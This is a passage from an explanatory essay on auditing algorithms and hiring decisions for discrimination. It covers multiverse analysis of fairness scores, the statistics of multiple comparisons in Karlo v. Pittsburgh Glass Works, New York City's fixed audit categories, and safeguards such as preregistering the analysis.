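The score was the larger of the gaps in true positive and false positive rates, so it ran from 0 for equal rates to 1 for the largest possible gap. For 94.51% of the models, the score varied by at least 0.9 depending on the evaluation, although the model and its predictions stayed the same. One model with typical variation scored 0.638 when Simson and colleagues used all the data and compared every racial group, but a perfect 0 under another evaluation.

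Part of this spread is probably noise. The two smallest racial groups made up only 0.33% of the data, so a single county may have had just a few people from each, and one different prediction could move a group's rate from 0 to 1. Some of the 28 options are also hard to defend, and Simson and colleagues strongly discourage leaving out small groups. But a company looking for a good score could still use the noise and the bad options to get one.

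Simson and colleagues propose reporting the score under every combination of choices, which psychologists call a multiverse analysis. This takes little computation for a finished model, because it doesn't need retraining. It makes it harder to present one favorable score as the whole result, but whoever lists the choices can still skew the range of scores by including weak options or omitting inconvenient ones. An auditor should settle the list and name the main analysis before calculating any scores.

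Later work examines companies that control what the auditor sees. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) considers a company that hides an unfair model by choosing which records to give the auditor. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) presents an audit that limits how much a provider can improve its measured fairness by altering its model's answers.

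### Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works

In the United States, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects workers aged 40 and over. Suppose an employer has 200 workers under 40, 200 in their forties and 200 aged 50 or over, and lays off 10% of the first group, 5% of the second and 15% of the third. Workers aged 40 and over then lose their jobs at the same rate as younger ones, 10%. But workers aged 50 and over lose theirs at twice the rate of everyone younger, 15% against 7.5%. The employer would prefer the first comparison, and the workers aged 50 and over would prefer the second.

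In *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works LLC* (2017), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, had to decide whether workers may use the second kind of comparison. The company made car glass, and its sales fell when the car industry declined in 2008. On March 31, 2009, it dismissed about 100 salaried employees across more than 40 locations or divisions. Managers had broad discretion over whom to dismiss. The company gave them no training or written guidelines, did not check for unequal effects and did not record its reasons. Several dismissed workers, all over 50, sued.

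Their expert, the management professor Michael Campion, compared dismissal rates above and below four age cutoffs. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania's *Memorandum Opinion and Order of Court* gives his results for 100 dismissals among 876 employees. The difference was 1.51 standard errors for workers aged 40 and over, and between 2.15 and 2.46 when the cutoff was 45, 50 or 55. Campion concluded that the layoffs had affected older workers more.

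The company's expert, the statistician James Rosenberger, objected that Campion had made several comparisons without correcting for them. The trial judge agreed, called the analysis "data-snooping, plain and simple", and excluded it. The judge also ruled that the ADEA did not allow a claim on behalf of workers over 50 alone.

The Third Circuit reversed the ruling on the ADEA. It reasoned that the law forbids discrimination based on age, not on membership in the class of people over 40. It relied partly on *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), where a state agency used a written test that Black candidates failed more often than white ones. The agency argued that it had promoted Black candidates at a higher rate overall. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Title VII protects individuals, and good treatment of some members of a group doesn't excuse discrimination against others.

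The company and its supporters warned that workers would "gerrymander" age groups to manufacture a case. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works LLC* summarizes the brief in which the Chamber made this argument. The EEOC's *Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Amicus Curiae* supported the workers. The court answered that judges can reject manipulated statistics without banning the whole type of claim. It also limited the choice of groups by letting workers set a minimum age but not a maximum, so they can't isolate those aged 50 to 55 if the employer favoured those over 55. Workers must also identify the practice that caused a significant disparity, and the employer can defend that practice by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

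The court held that the trial judge had applied too strict a standard to data snooping. Failing to correct for multiple comparisons may weaken evidence without making it inadmissible, although a serious enough error can still justify excluding it. The court left the trial judge to decide whether Campion's analysis was reliable enough and whether he had properly fixed a data error involving employees of a closed plant. The trial judge apparently never ruled on these questions. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works LLC*, the remaining parties settled privately and the case closed in May 2017.

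### Were the age differences significant?

Campion's largest result, 2.46 standard errors, has a two-sided p-value of about 0.014. The smallest of the three significant results, 2.15 standard errors, has a p-value of about 0.032. The Bonferroni threshold for four tests is 0.0125, so even the largest result narrowly misses it. Rosenberger counted five tests, which lowers the threshold to 0.01.

This correction is too strict because the groups overlap. Everyone aged 55 or over is also in the other three groups, so a chance excess of dismissals among the oldest workers would raise all four results. The legal blog Schachtman Law makes the same objection. The overlap also weakens Campion's argument that several significant results were a kind of replication, since those results come partly from the same people.

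A correction can allow for the overlap between the groups if the employees' ages are known. Suppose, for illustration, that 75% of employees were at least 40, 60% at least 45, 40% at least 50 and 20% at least 55. The corrected p-value for the largest result would be about 0.046, which is just significant at the 5% level. Rosenberger's fifth group was workers aged 60 and over, whom Campion left out because only 14 of them had lost their jobs. If they were 10% of employees, including them would raise the p-value to about 0.056, and the result would no longer be significant.

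Campion also ran the comparisons on six versions of the data, some of which added an earlier round of layoffs or people recorded as retired. The trial judge rejected the five extra versions as speculation. Rosenberger's correction counted age groups but not versions of the data, though a fair count of the choices available to Campion would include both.

The lack of a significant result for workers aged 40 and over was weak evidence in the company's favour. Employees under 40 lost their jobs at 69% of the rate of those aged 40 and over, which fails the four-fifths test as Campion applied it to dismissals. Comparing only these two groups would have missed the disparity because the comparison had too little statistical power.

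The Third Circuit also mentions treating age as a number and testing whether the chance of dismissal rises with it. This needs only one test and no age groups, although a simple version could miss an effect that begins suddenly at 50. Schachtman Law asks why Campion didn't start this way, and also criticizes the appeals court for being too lenient with expert evidence. The criticism has some merit, because a jury may struggle to judge how many comparisons an expert made. But excluding the evidence because it lacked one particular correction would also have been a mistake, since that correction did not suit the data.

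### Where the law stands

The Third Circuit's decision conflicts with those of three other federal appeals courts. The Second Circuit rejected such claims in 1989, the Sixth in a non-binding opinion in 1991 and the Eighth in 1999. The Eighth Circuit feared that employers would have to equalize layoffs across a "virtually infinite" number of age groups, and might start considering age to do so. The Third Circuit replied that a disparity alone doesn't make an employer liable.

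*Subgroup Analysis in Disparate Impact Age Discrimination Cases* (McAllister, 2019) still described the lower courts as split. Workers over 50 with the same statistics could therefore bring a claim in Pittsburgh but probably not in New York, which is in the Second Circuit. Duane Morris' *Discrimination Class Action Review* (2024) reports a later case in which an employer sought dismissal because the claim concerned only part of the protected age group. An April 2025 executive order told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, but it did not change the ADEA, which lets workers sue for themselves.

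### Fixed categories in audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 fixes the categories for a hiring audit in advance, which avoids the dispute over choosing groups. This stops employers from replacing race with a more convenient grouping and critics from searching through thousands of groups for the worst result. Fixed categories also make it easier to compare audits of different tools or from different years.

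An audit that checks only a fixed list of groups misses disparities affecting groups outside that list. Because the city's categories leave out age, a tool that rejected every applicant over 50 could pass with perfect impact ratios. A developer who knows the categories can also equalize selection rates across them while leaving finer groups worse off, as in fairness gerrymandering.

Even under this rule, an auditor may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it contains less than 2% of the data, but must explain why and still report the category's selection rate. Employers can also pool data, which can hide adverse impact in individual positions, as in the pymetrics audit. A fixed list therefore works best as a minimum that every audit must report, with a separate search for other groups.

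### Groups that no law names

A search may find a group that no law protects, such as applicants with a career gap. The employer can still face a discrimination claim if it treats women in that group worse than men in it. In *Phillips v. Martin Marietta* (1971), the US Supreme Court considered a company that hired fathers of preschool-age children but not mothers. Most of the people it hired for the job were women, so its overall figures showed no bias against women. The Court held that the company could not have one policy for mothers and another for fathers without a special justification, even though parents of young children were not a protected class.

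The women with a career gap have a similar argument, and *Teal* also supports them, because better treatment of other women would not make up for the harm to them. The effect-defined group shows where sex affects decisions, but not everyone in it is a victim. The men in it have no such complaint, because being recorded as men helps them.

*Karlo* helps them less than it may seem to. The Third Circuit stressed that age is continuous, whereas courts usually treat race and sex as categories. The court reasoned that the evidence in *Teal* would probably not have shown an effect of race if it had omitted some of the Black employees who took the test. An employer could make the same objection to statistics that cover only women with a career gap. The objection is weaker if the auditor has evidence that a specific rule treats women's career gaps differently from men's, because the case would then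 resemble *Phillips*.

A harder case is a group in which no protected attribute makes a difference. Suppose a hiring model rejects qualified people who have changed careers twice, whatever their race, sex or age. An effect-based audit of those attributes would miss these applicants, but a search for errors might find them. They lose as much from a wrongful rejection as anyone else. They may find it harder to object than members of a familiar group, because they don't know they have anything in common.

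The argument against giving every such group legal protection is that discrimination law addresses more than individual mistakes. Race and sex have affected people's access to jobs, housing and education for generations, while one model's mistake about career changers may not occur anywhere else. Meding and Hagendorff similarly argue that sensitive categories have social roots and that auditors should not select them arbitrarily. Protecting every such group would also be impractical because, as Kearns and colleagues pointed out, a search can always find some group that an imperfect model has wronged. An employer could not know in advance which groups the law would protect.

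These arguments justify limiting who can sue for discrimination, but they don't justify ignoring the other groups. If a model rejects qualified people for no good reason, its owner should fix it, and a regulator could require the fix under a general standard of accuracy or care. To bring a discrimination claim, the rejected people would still have to link their treatment to a protected attribute.

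### Safeguards and their costs

An auditor who doesn't know which groups a search will find can still register the search procedure. The plan would specify the sensitive attribute, the effect, the outcome, the characteristics the search may use, the smallest allowed group, the software settings and the final test. Registration makes it harder to change the analysis after seeing the results, but it works only if the auditor hasn't already looked at the data. A company could also learn from a public plan what to optimize for, so the auditor could deposit the plan with a third party until the company has handed over its records. The main drawback is that the auditor has to report any unexpected pattern as exploratory and leave it for another test.

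**Keeping test data with a third party.** Splitting the records gives little protection if the auditor can keep returning to the second half, because every extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. A university or regulator could hold the second half and run only the tests in the registered plan, but this adds expense and gives another organization access to sensitive personal data. Splitting also reduces statistical power. An effect that the auditor would detect 80% of the time with all the records would be detected only about 51% of the time with half of them. And if the company chose which records to supply, both halves could contain the same distortion.

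A full list of the groups searched lets readers see how extensively the auditor searched and apply their own statistical correction. For a tree or an optimized rule, a list of every candidate could be impossibly long, so the auditor can instead publish the code and the range of rules it could have selected. The public report may have to omit small groups to protect people's privacy. A company may also avoid searching if it fears that opponents will use every suspicious result in court. Regulators could reduce this fear by treating unconfirmed findings as leads rather than admissions.

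An auditor can check whether a pattern lasts by using next year's applications, which neither the auditor nor the company has seen when the auditor chooses the group. But waiting can harm the people affected. If a hiring tool lowers the approval rate by 10 points for a group of women, and 500 of them apply each year, a year's delay means about 50 fewer approvals. An auditor who can query the model can write new applications and test the finding within days. If the company has changed the model in the meantime, a failed confirmation doesn't show that the original finding was wrong.

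Pittsburgh Glass Works could not repeat its 2009 layoffs to produce new data, and splitting the 100 dismissals would have left too few for a useful test. In half the data, a true difference as large as Campion's best result would have been only 1.74 standard errors from zero on average. For a one-time event like this, the most practical safeguard is to choose the comparison before seeing who lost their jobs, or to run a single test that treats age as a number.

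Being too cautious can leave real harm undiscovered. Suppose an auditor tests 100 groups, ten of which the attribute harms, and each test has 80% power at the 5% level. Without a correction, the auditor would expect to find eight of the ten and raise four or five false alarms. With a Bonferroni correction, false alarms would almost disappear, but the auditor would expect to find only two or three of the harmed groups. Testing without the correction makes sense when a flag only leads someone to inspect a model or submit more test applications. An auditor should demand evidence that passes the corrected test before publicly accusing a company, and so should a court before awarding damages.
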